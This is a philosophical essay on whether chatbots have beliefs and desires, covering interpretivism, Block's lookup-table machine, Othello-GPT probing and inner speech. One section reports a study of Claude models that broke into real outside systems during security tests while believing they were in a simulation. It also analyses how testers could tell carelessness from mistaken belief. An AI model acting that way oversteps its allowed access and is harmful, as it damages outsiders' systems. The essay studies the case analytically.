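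On a standard theory from Saul Kripke, people introduce a name by intending to use it for a particular thing. If ChatGPT intended to use "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, the theory can explain the new name without being modified. According to interpretivism, ChatGPT has beliefs and intentions, including the intention to use the name this way, if they explain its behaviour well.

Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by whether its predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. The claim that an apple falls because it wants to is easy to apply but predicts almost nothing, since we have no independent way to tell when the apple wants to fall. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, might fool someone for a while, but we can predict its mistakes better by treating it as a table of stock replies than by treating it as having beliefs. By contrast, if a user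 tells a current model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model may say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. Its weights and training explain these answers, but nobody could easily derive the answers from them. Anyone who assumes that the model believes what the user said can predict the answers immediately.

A bibliotechnist could try to trace the reference of the new name to someone other than the people who wrote the training data. Lederman and Mahowald reply to four versions of this idea:

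- The people who rated the model's answers during training: models without this training also seem to produce meaningful text.
- The designers, whose intentions explain how a thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought of: if one team built a model to measure the probability of sentences and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred.
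- The user, who wants the made-up name to refer to someone: a program that generates random prompts might produce the same request by chance.
- The reader, who takes the name to refer: if a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" on nights before rain, people could learn about the weather from it, but the croak still wouldn't be a word.

Lederman and Mahowald consider the reader the most promising of these options, but the designers may be a better one. Hospital software that replaces patients' names with codes such as "Patient 0417" introduces new names all day. Each code refers to a patient because the people who set up the system intended it to, and nobody thinks the software intends anything. The picture also has a parallel in software that draws a diagram and labels the parts "Node 1" and "Node 2". *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also traces reference to the designers, while Hattiangadi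 and Schoubye would deny that "Marion Starlight" means anything. Unlike the hospital software, the chatbot can go on to answer almost any question about Marion Starlight. An interpretivist can treat this ability as good evidence, but it would be equally good evidence if the chatbot had called him Robespierre.

Lederman and Mahowald claim only that novel reference provides "some evidence" that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. In the earlier version, they add that it should have some effect on anyone who gives interpretivism a chance of being true. Let B be the claim that models have beliefs and I the claim that interpretivism is true. Then

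$$P(B) = P(I)\,P(B \mid I) + P(\text{not-}I)\,P(B \mid \text{not-}I)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that someone's credence in interpretivism is 0.3, and that their credence in B is 0.6 if interpretivism is true and 0.1 if it is false. Their overall credence in B is then 0.25. If novel reference raises the 0.6 to 0.8 and changes nothing else, their overall credence rises to 0.31. Lederman and Mahowald also stress that their notion of belief is undemanding. Spiders and fish may have beliefs in this sense, and a model could have them without being conscious.

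### What does a chatbot want?

Frankish tried predicting a chatbot's answers from the intentional stance. He asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, where the novelist Balzac was married, and it named Berdychiv in Ukraine. He went on to ask whether Balzac was in Rome on the day of his wedding, where his bride was that day, and where Sally should go if Balzac is her favourite author and she wants to visit the town where he was married. All the answers fitted Berdychiv. Frankish thinks that we could have predicted them only by ascribing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married there. (In another trial it said Paris.)

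Frankish is much less willing to ascribe desires to chatbots. A person who answers a question usually wants to inform or help someone. From the intentional stance, we ascribe the desires that a system ought to have given its needs, and Frankish argues that a chatbot has no needs that informing people would meet. He therefore ascribes only a desire to play what he calls the chat game, which means trying to give replies that count as cooperative by the standards of human conversation. On his account, ChatGPT says that Balzac was married in Berdychiv because it wants to play this game and believes that saying so is a good move. Frankish calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have a great many beliefs and almost no desires.

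Someone could object that we can interpret people as playing the chat game too. Frankish replies that what people say is bound up with everything else they do, and that we must ascribe many more desires to them to predict all of it. This is a good reply, but it counts against applying his conclusion to agents built on language models. *AI Wellbeing* discusses characters in a simulated town called Smallville, each run by software that stores observations and plans as text and consults a language model about what to do next. One character's starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their suggestions. It would be very hard to explain all these conversations without ascribing to the character a desire to hold the party.

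Even if the character has no needs, as Frankish could insist, Dennett's theory gives us no reason to withhold a desire from it when ascribing that desire improves our predictions. His method uses a system's needs only as a guide to its desires.

### What the belief "this is a simulation" explains

The beliefs and desires we ascribe to an agent matter a good deal when it does something harmful. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

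The natural explanation is that the models believed they were in a simulation. This is what a rational agent would have believed at the start, given what the testers had told it. It makes sense of the break-ins, and of the lack of concealment, since there is little reason to hide an attack on something that isn't real. But the belief explains these things only in combination with what the models wanted. Suppose a model values finishing its task at $b$, regards harm to real outsiders as a cost of $h$, and has a credence of $p$ that it is in a simulation. It will go ahead if

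$$b > (1 - p)\,h$$

If harming outsiders matters to the model 100 times as much as finishing the task, it will go ahead only if $p$ is above 0.99. If harm matters only twice as much, any $p$ above 0.5 is enough. So the same break-in could come from a careful agent that is almost certain it is in a simulation, or from a careless one that thinks this is only slightly more likely than not.

Developers would need to know whether a model was careful but mistaken or simply careless, because a careful model needs to get better at recognising what is real, while a careless one needs to care more about harm. They could gradually strengthen the evidence that the targets are real and see when the model stops. They could also see whether it checks when it easily could. If Anthropic is right that the models were reckless, a mistaken belief is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

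The intentional stance faces a further difficulty here because it assumes that the system is rational, and a rational agent doesn't discount strong evidence. People sometimes discount it too. An office worker who is expecting a fire drill may smell smoke and still stroll to the exit, and we would say that he stubbornly believes it is a drill. But we might also explain what the models did from the design stance. Perhaps training on many simulated exercises had given them a habit of continuing whatever the evidence. To tell these explanations apart, testers could convince a model that its targets are real. A model that had stubbornly believed it was in a simulation, but cared about harm, would then stop, while one acting from habit would continue. If it continued, the belief "this is a simulation" would add nothing to our predictions, and by Dennett's rule we shouldn't ascribe it.

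### Starting from ordinary observation

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think we can observe what a chatbot does without first choosing a theory of belief. If we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, they say, it understands the question and answers that it is Paris. They then use connections between mental states to infer that it has others. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them. Answering is an action, actions require intentions, and intentions require goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

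They treat the behaviour as strong evidence of belief, not as what having beliefs consists in. Someone who finds Jones standing over a corpse with a knife can reasonably conclude that Jones is the murderer, even though he might be innocent. Likewise, they argue, the mere possibility of a mindless system that talks like a person shouldn't shake our confidence. A representationalist could therefore accept their argument but not Dennett's.

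Cappelen and Dever defend their starting point by arguing that people are extremely good at detecting minds. They would put the success rate well over 99%, since hardly anyone takes a refrigerator for a thinker or another person for an object. They say that even ELIZA fooled people only briefly. DeVita responds to this kind of argument in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (2026), suggesting that our ability to read minds probably evolved to deal with creatures like ourselves and misfires on chatbots.

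DeVita's point is strong. A vending machine that has accepted every real coin and rejected every button has a perfect record, but the record doesn't show how it would do with good forgeries. Our record of ascribing minds to fluent talkers has a similar limit, because until recently almost all of them were people. Cappelen and Dever consider a version of this worry and reply that people also ascribe minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. But our willingness to ascribe minds widely doesn't show that we would be right to.

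The argument that connects answering questions with knowing the answers is harder to resist. Someone who accepts that ChatGPT answered the question but denies that it knows the answer has to explain why it keeps getting such questions right.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend a more modest position in *Deflating Deflationism*. They think it is reasonable to ascribe undemanding mental states such as beliefs and desires, but not consciousness, to chatbots until someone finds a good reason not to. One such reason would be that a model's abilities don't generalise, as when a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on everyone else's. But the cause of a failure matters. A model may miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" because it receives the word as a few tokens instead of as letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Researchers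 would have to measure whether models are consistent enough overall.

### Thermostats and robot vacuums

If being predictable in this way is enough for belief, too many things may count as believers. DeVita points out that we could say a robot vacuum wants to survey a flat for dust and clean it, but argues that this explanation "isn't tracking reality". Similarly, the chess computer Deep Blue might just be crunching data, not pondering its moves. DeVita mainly worries that describing language models in the same vocabulary will make people think the models have the psychology of living things.

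An interpretivist will deny that there is any further reality to track, but still needs something to say about thermostats and vacuums.

One reply, given by supplemented interpretivists, is to add extra conditions. Dennett requires that ascribing beliefs to a system explain it better than treating it as an artefact does. This excludes a typical robot vacuum, which turns when its bumper touches something and returns to its dock when the battery runs low. Anyone who knows this can predict what the vacuum will do without ascribing desires to it. Frankish argues that chatbots are different, because someone who knows only that a chatbot is designed to give suitable replies cannot predict which replies it will give.

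Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model would not lose its beliefs under this condition if researchers found another way to predict it. In their view, research into a model's inner workings is no more a reason to deny that it has beliefs than neuroscience is a reason to deny that we do. The explanations such research produces are much harder to use than explanations that cite beliefs. So the condition should compare the explanations themselves, regardless of what a particular interpreter knows. For a thermostat, the mechanical explanation is both simple and accurate, so ascribing a belief gains us nothing.

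A bigger problem is deciding which extra conditions to include. Requiring a shared world and a history of learning from it brings the account close to Davidson's view, while requiring the right internal states brings it close to representationalism. So an interpretivist who adds conditions still has to settle most of the disagreements between Davidson, Dennett and the representationalists.

Another reply is that belief comes in degrees. Dennett thinks any line between systems that really have beliefs and systems that are merely convenient to treat that way would be arbitrary. A thermostat has at most a couple of very unspecific beliefs, a dog has many more, and a person has an enormous number. As *AI Wellbeing* explains, the dispositionalist Eric Schwitzgebel holds a related view: a creature with only some of the usual dispositions to act, think and feel is a borderline believer. A language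 model that acts and reasons as though the museum is closed, but feels nothing, would be such a case. This reply makes it less embarrassing to attribute beliefs to a thermostat, but it leaves open how much belief is enough for anything we care about.

Chalmers's notion of quasi-belief avoids the problem by leaving open whether being interpretable amounts to believing. A thermostat may well have quasi-beliefs, but that would not show that it has beliefs. In the simulation case, investigators can say that a model quasi-believed that its targets were unreal, and can test this in the ways described above, without deciding whether the model really believed it. DeVita objects that such explanations are hollow because they are psychological in name only, and that an interpreter who uses them might miss rich computational states with no human counterpart. But an explanation that correctly predicts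 when a model will stop an attack is hardly hollow. Interpreters could indeed miss unfamiliar states, but researchers can look for those states and ascribe quasi-beliefs as well.

DeVita proposes describing models in neutral terms instead. In a "K-state", which replaces knowledge, the system receives a query, finds the relevant part of its stored information and produces a single correct answer. A "B-state", which replaces belief, adds an estimate of certainty between 0 and 1. A "D-state", which replaces desire, ranks the possible answers against a goal. These terms don't solve the problem. A library catalogue that returns the right shelf number seems to be in a K-state, so the new terms also apply too widely. We also can't call part of the stored information relevant to a question about the sky without already knowing what that information is about.

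### Fictionalism about chatbots

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) interprets the same everyday practice very differently. Chatbots provide health information and write newspaper columns, and it may sometimes be better to trust them than to trust other people. Yet widely held theories of meaning imply that their outputs are meaningless, because they are not produced with communicative intentions. Mallory argues that the outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe in which we treat the chatbot as a speaker.

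People can learn real facts from make-believe. The philosopher Kendall Walton gives the example of telling someone that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. The listener learns where the town is by imagining a boot, without thinking that Italy is one. Likewise, a user can learn from a chatbot that the museum is closed on Mondays by treating its output as testimony. Mallory is mainly concerned with meaning, but if we extend the idea to belief, a Claude model believes that it is in a simulation only in the sense in which Crotone is on a boot.

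Cappelen and Dever object that people who are pretending can stop, and can choose what they pretend in a way that chatbot users can't. A child can stop treating a tree stump as a bear, or decide that it is a wolf, but someone who asks ChatGPT for directions can't simply decide what it has told them. This objection isn't decisive, because facts can constrain pretence too. Someone who pictures Italy as a boot to find Crotone can't decide which part of the boot the town is on, because that depends on the coastline.

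Fictionalists and followers of Dennett could agree about everything a model will do, and even that ascribing beliefs to it is the best way to predict its behaviour, but still disagree about whether it literally has beliefs. But we also ascribe beliefs to one another largely to predict behaviour, so a fictionalist has to explain why these ascriptions are literally true of people and only make-believe for models. One possible explanation is that people have inner states that carry the content of their beliefs and guide what they do, and models don't. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, investigate whether language models have internal representations as well as dispositions to act.

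## The case that belief needs the right inner structure

Representationalists think two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even though only one of them had beliefs. If they are right, being predictable isn't enough for belief, and finding out whether a language model believes something requires examining how it produces its answers. The best-known argument for their view is based on an imaginary machine that converses perfectly well but seems to have no thoughts.

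### A machine that looks up every reply

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, starts from the fact that people could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Suppose a team of programmers lists every one in which one party's replies are all sensible, and stores the list in a machine. To give the replies a consistent personality, the programmers write what Block's Aunt Bertha might say. An interrogator types sentence A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its next sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints the sentence that follows. This continues until the hour is up.

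The machine has a sensible reply to anything, yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares it to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We might think Jones was a genius until we learned his method. The intuition is that it matters how a system produces its behaviour. Block claims only that some processes are too simple to count as intelligent, and he would call Martians intelligent even if their psychology were very different from ours. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason rather than belief in particular, but something without thoughts can hardly believe that a museum is closed.

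Block objects that the machine only looks things up, so he says it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. This differs from Davidson's objection that a programmer supplies a machine's meanings.

A language model can't work like this. Block starts from an estimate that there are about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

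$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A model with a trillion weights stores only $10^{12}$ numbers. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite evidence that networks can stop relying on memory. Researchers trained one to do modular addition, which is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first it got all the training examples right but did badly on new ones. Much later in training it learned a general method, which amounts to adding positions on a circle, and did well on new examples too.

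Block mentions a more realistic worry, a hybrid machine that combines a fairly small store of conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. People in an hour-long test get bored, ramble and misread things, so such a machine might do as well as most of them. A language model could rely on a much larger set of tricks. Researchers have to look at how it works to find out whether it does, and the answer may vary from task to task.

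Interpretivists can answer Block by adding a condition. Dennett, responding to an early version of the argument in 1978, proposed that an intelligent system must produce its sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the resources needed. Block replies that this is a condition on internal processing, so adding it concedes his point. The condition also faces a dilemma. If a thinker must avoid the explosion altogether, people may fail, since our brains may only postpone it long enough to get by. If postponing it is enough, some compressed version of Block's machine may pass.

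An interpretivist who excludes lookup tables as believers concedes only that some inner structures rule out belief. They can still deny that a believer needs a separate inner state for each belief.

Another reply is that we can learn nothing about belief from a machine that could never exist. Block answers that he needs only a logical possibility, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is. Whether this answer works against interpretivists depends on what they claim. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne reads Dennett and Davidson as holding that we can know a priori, without any observation, that ideal judgements about someone's beliefs are correct. A merely conceivable counterexample would refute that claim. If interpretivism is only a claim about the systems we actually meet, Block's machine matters much less.

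An interpretivist could also accept that the machine has beliefs, because the easiest way to predict its replies is to ask what Aunt Bertha would think. But it seems more natural to say that the pattern in its replies reflects the beliefs the programmers imagined Aunt Bertha having. To say this, an interpreter has to know how the machine got its replies.

Davidson has a simpler answer, since a machine that only exchanges text shares no objects with its interpreter except the text. Block anticipates this kind of reply by extending the example to a robot. If the robot's senses can register only finitely many patterns in a given time, programmers could in principle list a response to each sequence of patterns. The robot would then hide from lions as reliably as we do. Davidson could deny that it thinks about lions only by appealing to its history, as he does with Swampman.

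### A body controlled from Mars

Byrne describes a similar case from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. The Body is a human body without a brain. A computer on Mars controls it, using a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do given any past history and current stimulation. Peacocke says that The Body has no propositional attitudes and is "just a Martian marionette". (Byrne also writes of "a hollow shell controlled from Mars", but this is the same example.)

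The story appeals both to the intuition that a puppet's movements express the puppeteer's thoughts and to the intuition that consulting a list isn't thinking. Byrne separates them by shrinking the computer and putting it inside The Body's head. He thinks this shouldn't change our opinion, so the Martians and the distance are only distractions. Without them, The Body is much like Block's robot, and an interpretivist can respond to both cases in the same way. Byrne considers Peacocke's verdict debatable.

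Language models often control things from far away. A museum robot might send its camera images to a data centre, where a model controls what the robot says and does. It would be odd if the system acquired beliefs only once an engineer moved the chips running the model into the robot's chest. A hidden human operator would matter, because we would then ascribe the beliefs to the operator.

But an interpreter who has to check for thinking puppeteers faces a regress. The Martians might be marionettes of Venusians, who might be marionettes of Plutonians, and the interpreter would have to know which of them think before deciding whether any of them does. Byrne is glad to remove the Martians' intentions from the story for this reason. If the important fact is that a certain kind of computer is in control, an interpreter can know that without already knowing anything about minds.

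### Byrne's ideal interpreter

Byrne takes the interpretivist's suitable interpreter to be an idealised human who starts with no knowledge of what the subject believes or wants. Dennett's interpreter uses our everyday methods, but with unlimited concentration and without mistakes about the physical facts. Davidson's works more like a scientist in an utterly strange land. Neither looks inside the subject's head, but Byrne says that interpretivism doesn't rule this out. If discovering that someone is a hollow shell would make us withdraw our ascriptions, we can tell the interpreter about it.

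Interpretivism is compatible with the mind depending closely on the physical world. Presumably the interpreter would judge two subjects differently only if they or their surroundings differed physically, so two subjects can't differ in belief without a physical difference. But interpretivism doesn't define belief in physical terms, because it refers to an interpreter who also has beliefs.

Byrne still rejects interpretivism. In one of his objections, someone walking alone in a forest glimpses a rabbit, thinks "a rabbit", shows no sign of having seen it and soon forgets it. The walker believed that there was a rabbit ahead, but nothing the walker did reveals this. Looking inside the walker's head might not help either, because it isn't an a priori truth that an interpreter could recognise the belief there. The interpreter would have to know what the walker would have said on meeting a rabbit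 hunter. Byrne says no ordinary interpreter has such knowledge, so an interpreter who did would no longer be an idealised version of us.

This objection is much weaker for language models. Suppose an agent booking museum tickets sees a notice that the café is shut, but the user never asks about food. Researchers can return to that point in the conversation and ask about lunch as many times and in as many ways as they like, which nobody can do with a walker. The evidence is still behavioural, but there is far more of it than Davidson's interpreter could have.

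### Solving for Karl

In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) describes the problem of interpreting a person, Karl. The interpreter is given all the physical facts about Karl and must "solve for the rest", meaning his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. The interpreter should state how strongly Karl believes or desires each proposition at each time, and express each proposition in both our language and Karl's.

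Lewis did not think anyone could carry this out. He was asking how the physical facts determine Karl's beliefs, not how an investigator might discover them. Byrne therefore says that Lewis is not an interpretivist. Lewis uses the interpreter to present the problem and could state it without one, whereas an interpreter is essential to interpretivism.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) admitted that he had put the problem in "an unduly individualistic way". It would be the right problem if Karl were a unique being, but there are others of his kind. A language model's kind is harder to identify. It might include only copies with the same weights, all language models, or perhaps even the people whose writing the model learned from.

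Chalmers distinguishes three kinds of interpretation by the facts they start from:

- Behavioural interpretation starts from what a system does. Chalmers puts Quine, Davidson and Dennett in this tradition.
- Physical interpretation starts from all the physical facts about a system, as Lewis's does.
- Computational interpretation starts from the algorithm a system is running and the states it is in, together with relevant facts about its environment. For a neural network, this includes its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history.

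A behavioural interpreter could not tell Block's machine from Aunt Bertha, but a physical or computational interpreter could find the machine's list of conversations. A computational interpreter also ignores differences that don't seem to matter, such as the brand of chip a model runs on. Nobody has all the physical facts about Karl, but Chalmers points out that researchers can have nearly all the computational facts about an AI system.

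They still need a theory to infer beliefs from these facts. Chalmers says that most theories of mental content rely on what a state carries information about, how the system uses that state, or both. Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while theories based on use often leave several interpretations open. An interpretivist can draw on both and still ascribe whichever beliefs make the best sense of the system as a whole. Unlike Davidson's, this interpretation has to make sense of the system's internal processing as well as its words and actions.

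### Do language models represent anything?

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation. Much of their evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as F5 and D6, with no rules or description of the board. The model learned to produce mostly legal moves.

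Millière and Buckner set out two of the conditions, information and use. To test for information, Li and colleagues trained probes on Othello-GPT's activations. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

This result alone doesn't show that the model uses the board state. A powerful probe could learn the rules of Othello and work out the board from traces of the moves, even if the model never used this information. So the researchers altered the activations as if a piece had changed colour. The model then predicted moves that fit the altered board, even for some positions that no legal game could reach.

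Fodor added that representations must influence behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. When people decide whether an object is a mop, they give less weight to what its maker intended than to its physical structure and how someone uses it. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern, but the researchers who tested it were reluctant to conclude that it had a causal model of mops, because they had seen only its answers. Anthropic has found more direct evidence in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model writes poetry, features for possible rhyme words become active before it starts the line that ends in the rhyme.

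Structural theories require the relations between representations to mirror the relations between the things they represent, as on a map. Researchers gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, a few examples that matched shades of red with their numerical colour codes, and it could then match shades of blue. They also rotated the whole colour space so that memorised codes would not help. This evidence is behavioural, so it supports a claim about inner structure only indirectly. Other researchers found that the internal vectors for colour words in text-only models partly match people's judgements of which colours are similar.

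Finally, some theories, like Coelho Mollo and Millière's, require a selection process. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is one, since it keeps weights that improve the model's predictions. They don't think it matters that training changes weights in a direction that reduces error, whereas evolution relies on random mutation. A critic could object that training selects for predicting text, not for representing the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a good way to predict text.

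The evidence is strongest for information and causal effect, which the Othello experiments test directly, and weakest for reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein mention research suggesting that Othello-GPT chooses moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. They also mention the "reversal curse", in which a model that handles "A is B" may fail with "B is A". They admit that even a robot vacuum may meet some of their conditions to some degree, though language models meet them much more fully.

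### From representing to believing

An inner state that represents the museum as closed could be part of a supposition, a story or a goal rather than a belief. According to representationalism, a belief must also play the right role in the system, which normally includes combining with desires to produce action. Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves and isn't trying to win, so it has no desires that its representation of the board could combine with.

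Goldstein and Levinstein therefore ask whether language models have stable dispositions to act, and their answer is tentative. Some of their evidence comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After playing as the responder, a GPT-3 version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers as the proposer. A GPT-4 version didn't change its offers, but after playing as the proposer it tended to ask for less as the responder. Coding agents provide better evidence, because they divide a large goal into smaller ones, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails.

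Goldstein and Levinstein have several reservations about agents. The user's prompt sets an agent's goals, and each session starts without memories of earlier ones. Training may also have given the agent competing tendencies rather than a unified set of desires. They consider sensitivity to wording potentially the most serious problem, since small changes can lead to very different behaviour.

The worries about goals and memory seem the least troubling. If an employee buys museum tickets because her boss asked her to, she still wants to get the tickets. She could also believe today that the museum is closed on Mondays, even if she were going to forget everything overnight. Instability is harder to dismiss, because neither an interpretivist nor a representationalist can say much about what a system believes if nothing guides its behaviour consistently.

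Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to settle more easily whether AI systems have beliefs. Behavioural evidence about models is more limited than behavioural evidence about people, but researchers can examine everything inside a model. This access gives representationalists an advantage only over interpretivists who don't consider this internal evidence.

### Why look inside?

Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, argues that it is a mistake to refuse to look at a system's inner workings. He is responding to a 2023 study in which Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychology and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. When a child passes a false-belief test, we can infer that the child is thinking partly because we know that children's brains are a lot like adults' brains.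 We know less about crows, but enough to make similar inferences. We have no such background knowledge about language models, and their training on huge amounts of internet text may give them ways of passing that no child has.

Grzankowski also worries that a system might only mimic intelligence. In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Investigators found that his success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer, and concluded that he was picking up unintended cues. Grzankowski admits that they discovered this by observing more behaviour. But no amount of observing its behaviour would show that Block's machine only mimics intelligence, so he wants to know whether a system processes its symbols because of what they mean.

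Grzankowski explains this idea using the philosopher Fred Dretske's work. Suppose an animal's brain has a state that reliably occurs when there is ripe fruit overhead. Through learning, this state comes to make the animal reach up, and it does so because it indicates fruit. The state then represents fruit, and this helps explain why the animal reaches. A thermostat's metal strip plays a similar role with temperature, but only because an engineer set it up that way. Grzankowski thinks training could give a language model representations of its own, as learning does for the animal.

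Grzankowski compares GPT-2 Small with Othello-GPT. Given an unfinished sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John then gives milk to someone, GPT-2 Small fills in "Mary". Researchers traced this to parts of the network that find the names, rule out any name that occurs twice and copy the one that remains. He thinks this process is dumb because it makes no use of what giving is. Othello-GPT seems to have built a model of the board and to use it to choose moves. If so, he says, it shows a real spark of intelligence.

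The contrast is a good one, but behaviour could also have revealed what GPT-2 Small was doing. Given the sentence "Mary went to the shops for John because John was ill, and the milk she bought was for", a system that relied only on the procedure for names would answer "Mary". In another of Grzankowski's examples, two models reject every Hispanic American mortgage applicant. One responds to a strange, financially irrelevant property that happens to coincide with being Hispanic American, while the other represents applicants' ethnicity and uses it. Grzankowski says that only the second is implementing racism. But behaviour could distinguish these models too, because they would treat new applicants differently as soon as the coincidence failed.

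In cases like these, knowing how a system works helps us predict what it would do in untested situations. Dennett's followers and dispositionalists therefore have as much reason to look inside as representationalists do. The theories differ only when two systems would behave alike in every possible situation but work differently inside. Block had to imagine an impossibly large machine for a clear example.

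### Davidson's denial of laws linking mind and mechanism

Davidson would deny that examining a model's internals could ever give us a formula for what it believes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains that he held that no strict laws connect mental states with physical states, or with other mental states. This claim is about minds in general, but it fits his later view that we can't tell what a machine thinks from its program. An interpreter ascribes beliefs by finding a reasonable pattern in what someone says and does, and descriptions of physical states or programs involve no standard of reasonableness.

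Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations that occurs whenever a model says the museum is closed on Mondays. On Davidson's view, there can't be a strict law that anything with this pattern believes the museum is closed on Mondays. If the model had the pattern but kept booking Monday visits, with nothing to explain why, we would have good reason to stop ascribing the belief to it.

This is a strong argument against reducing beliefs to internal states, but it doesn't show that internal states can't be evidence of beliefs. No strict law connects blushing with embarrassment, yet a blush is often good evidence that someone is embarrassed. Chalmers imagines something more ambitious, a complete theory that would let us work out all of an AI system's attitudes from the facts about its algorithm and environment. He isn't sure such a theory is possible, and Davidson's view implies that it isn't,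 at least if the theory consists of strict laws. But Chalmers also thinks partial theories, limited to certain systems or attitudes, would be useful, and Davidson's argument doesn't rule those out.

Davidson's view that reasons are causes also gives an interpreter grounds for wanting internal evidence. People often have several reasons for doing something but act on only one, and he thought the reason they act on is the one that causes the action. Suppose an agent believes that the museum is closed on Mondays and that the user prefers Tuesdays, and it suggests Tuesday. Either belief would make sense of the suggestion. If researchers suppress the activations associated with the Monday closure and the agent still suggests Tuesday, that is some evidence that it was acting on the user's preference.

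The researchers can run this experiment only if they already know which activations go with the Monday closure, and they learn this by interpreting what the model says and does. So internal evidence can help an interpreter choose between two accounts that both make sense of the model's words and actions, but on Davidson's view it can't justify an account that makes no sense of them.

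## Does belief require inner speech?

When people look inward for their own beliefs, they usually find a voice, not activations or patterns of behaviour. A human assistant asked for Monday tickets may silently say "No, they're closed on Mondays", and it is natural to think that the believing happens in that silent speech. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates defines an opinion as talk that someone has held "in silence with oneself". If he is right, a system without inner speech has no beliefs, however predictable it is and whatever researchers find inside it.

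### Judging in words

Socrates' definition can't be right as it stands, because the assistant, while asleep, still believes that the museum is closed on Mondays. A defender of the requirement can instead say that believing something is being ready to judge it true when the question comes up, which a sleeper can be. If people can make such judgments only in inner speech, a creature that can't talk to itself can't judge, and so can't be ready to judge. This is the strongest version of the requirement, and it depends on that claim about how people judge.

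Several philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accept that claim for at least some judgments. Wade Munroe holds that a silent sentence can function as a judgment if a "feeling of rightness" accompanies it. The feeling signals to the mind's monitoring system that the question is settled, so the person stops inquiring and acts. Keith Frankish describes a woman deciding whether to go to a party with colleagues. She asks herself what it will be like, remembers earlier parties, and silently says that Henry will probably be there. This makes her think about how tiring Henry is, and she tells herself that she won't go. Frankish counts the silent sentences as parts of her thinking because each one sets a smaller problem that automatic processes can solve. He also thinks the last one commits her to staying at home, much as telling a friend would.

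Munroe also argues that inner speech can be necessary using the example of mental arithmetic. Someone doing a long sum in their head may silently repeat "six" until they need to carry it. On an influential theory of working memory, the mind stores only the sound, so the person has to interpret it as a number again before using it. The sum then depends on inner speech. But in *Talking to Ourselves*, Munroe claims only that inner speech is the necessary vehicle for conceptual processing "in certain cases". The person could also have written the six on paper, so the sum requires some way of keeping an intermediate result, but not necessarily inner speech.

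Christopher Gauker claims that all conceptual thought occurs in inner speech. He takes inner speech to consist of silent events in the brain that are themselves words and sentences of a natural language, and he thinks the voice we seem to hear is only a picture of them. Nikola Kompa similarly counts any thought with meaning and grammatical structure as inner speech, even if it is unconscious. These views make it more plausible that belief requires inner speech by making inner speech much harder to detect. If it needn't be heard or even conscious, people can't tell by introspection whether they have it, and a language model that prepares sentences internally might have it too.

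Peter Carruthers once argued that thought occurs in inner speech, but he now holds that beliefs and judgments are always unconscious. In his view, a silent sentence is only evidence of what we are judging, and we often misread it. Munroe and Frankish disagree, but they claim only that some judgments take place in inner speech. Nobody has settled this dispute. Even if Carruthers is wrong, belief would strictly require inner speech only if every judgment took place in it.

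### Inner speech as one disposition among many

Inner speech has a smaller role in liberal dispositionalism, the theory Schwitzgebel describes in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will tend to say so if asked and to avoid wearing them. A behaviourist would count only behavioural dispositions like these. Schwitzgebel adds dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling revolted by the dungarees or silently saying something rude about them, and cognitive dispositions, such as thinking less of a friend's taste for wearing them. On this theory, having the belief is having enough of these dispositions, whatever kind of brain or machinery produces them.

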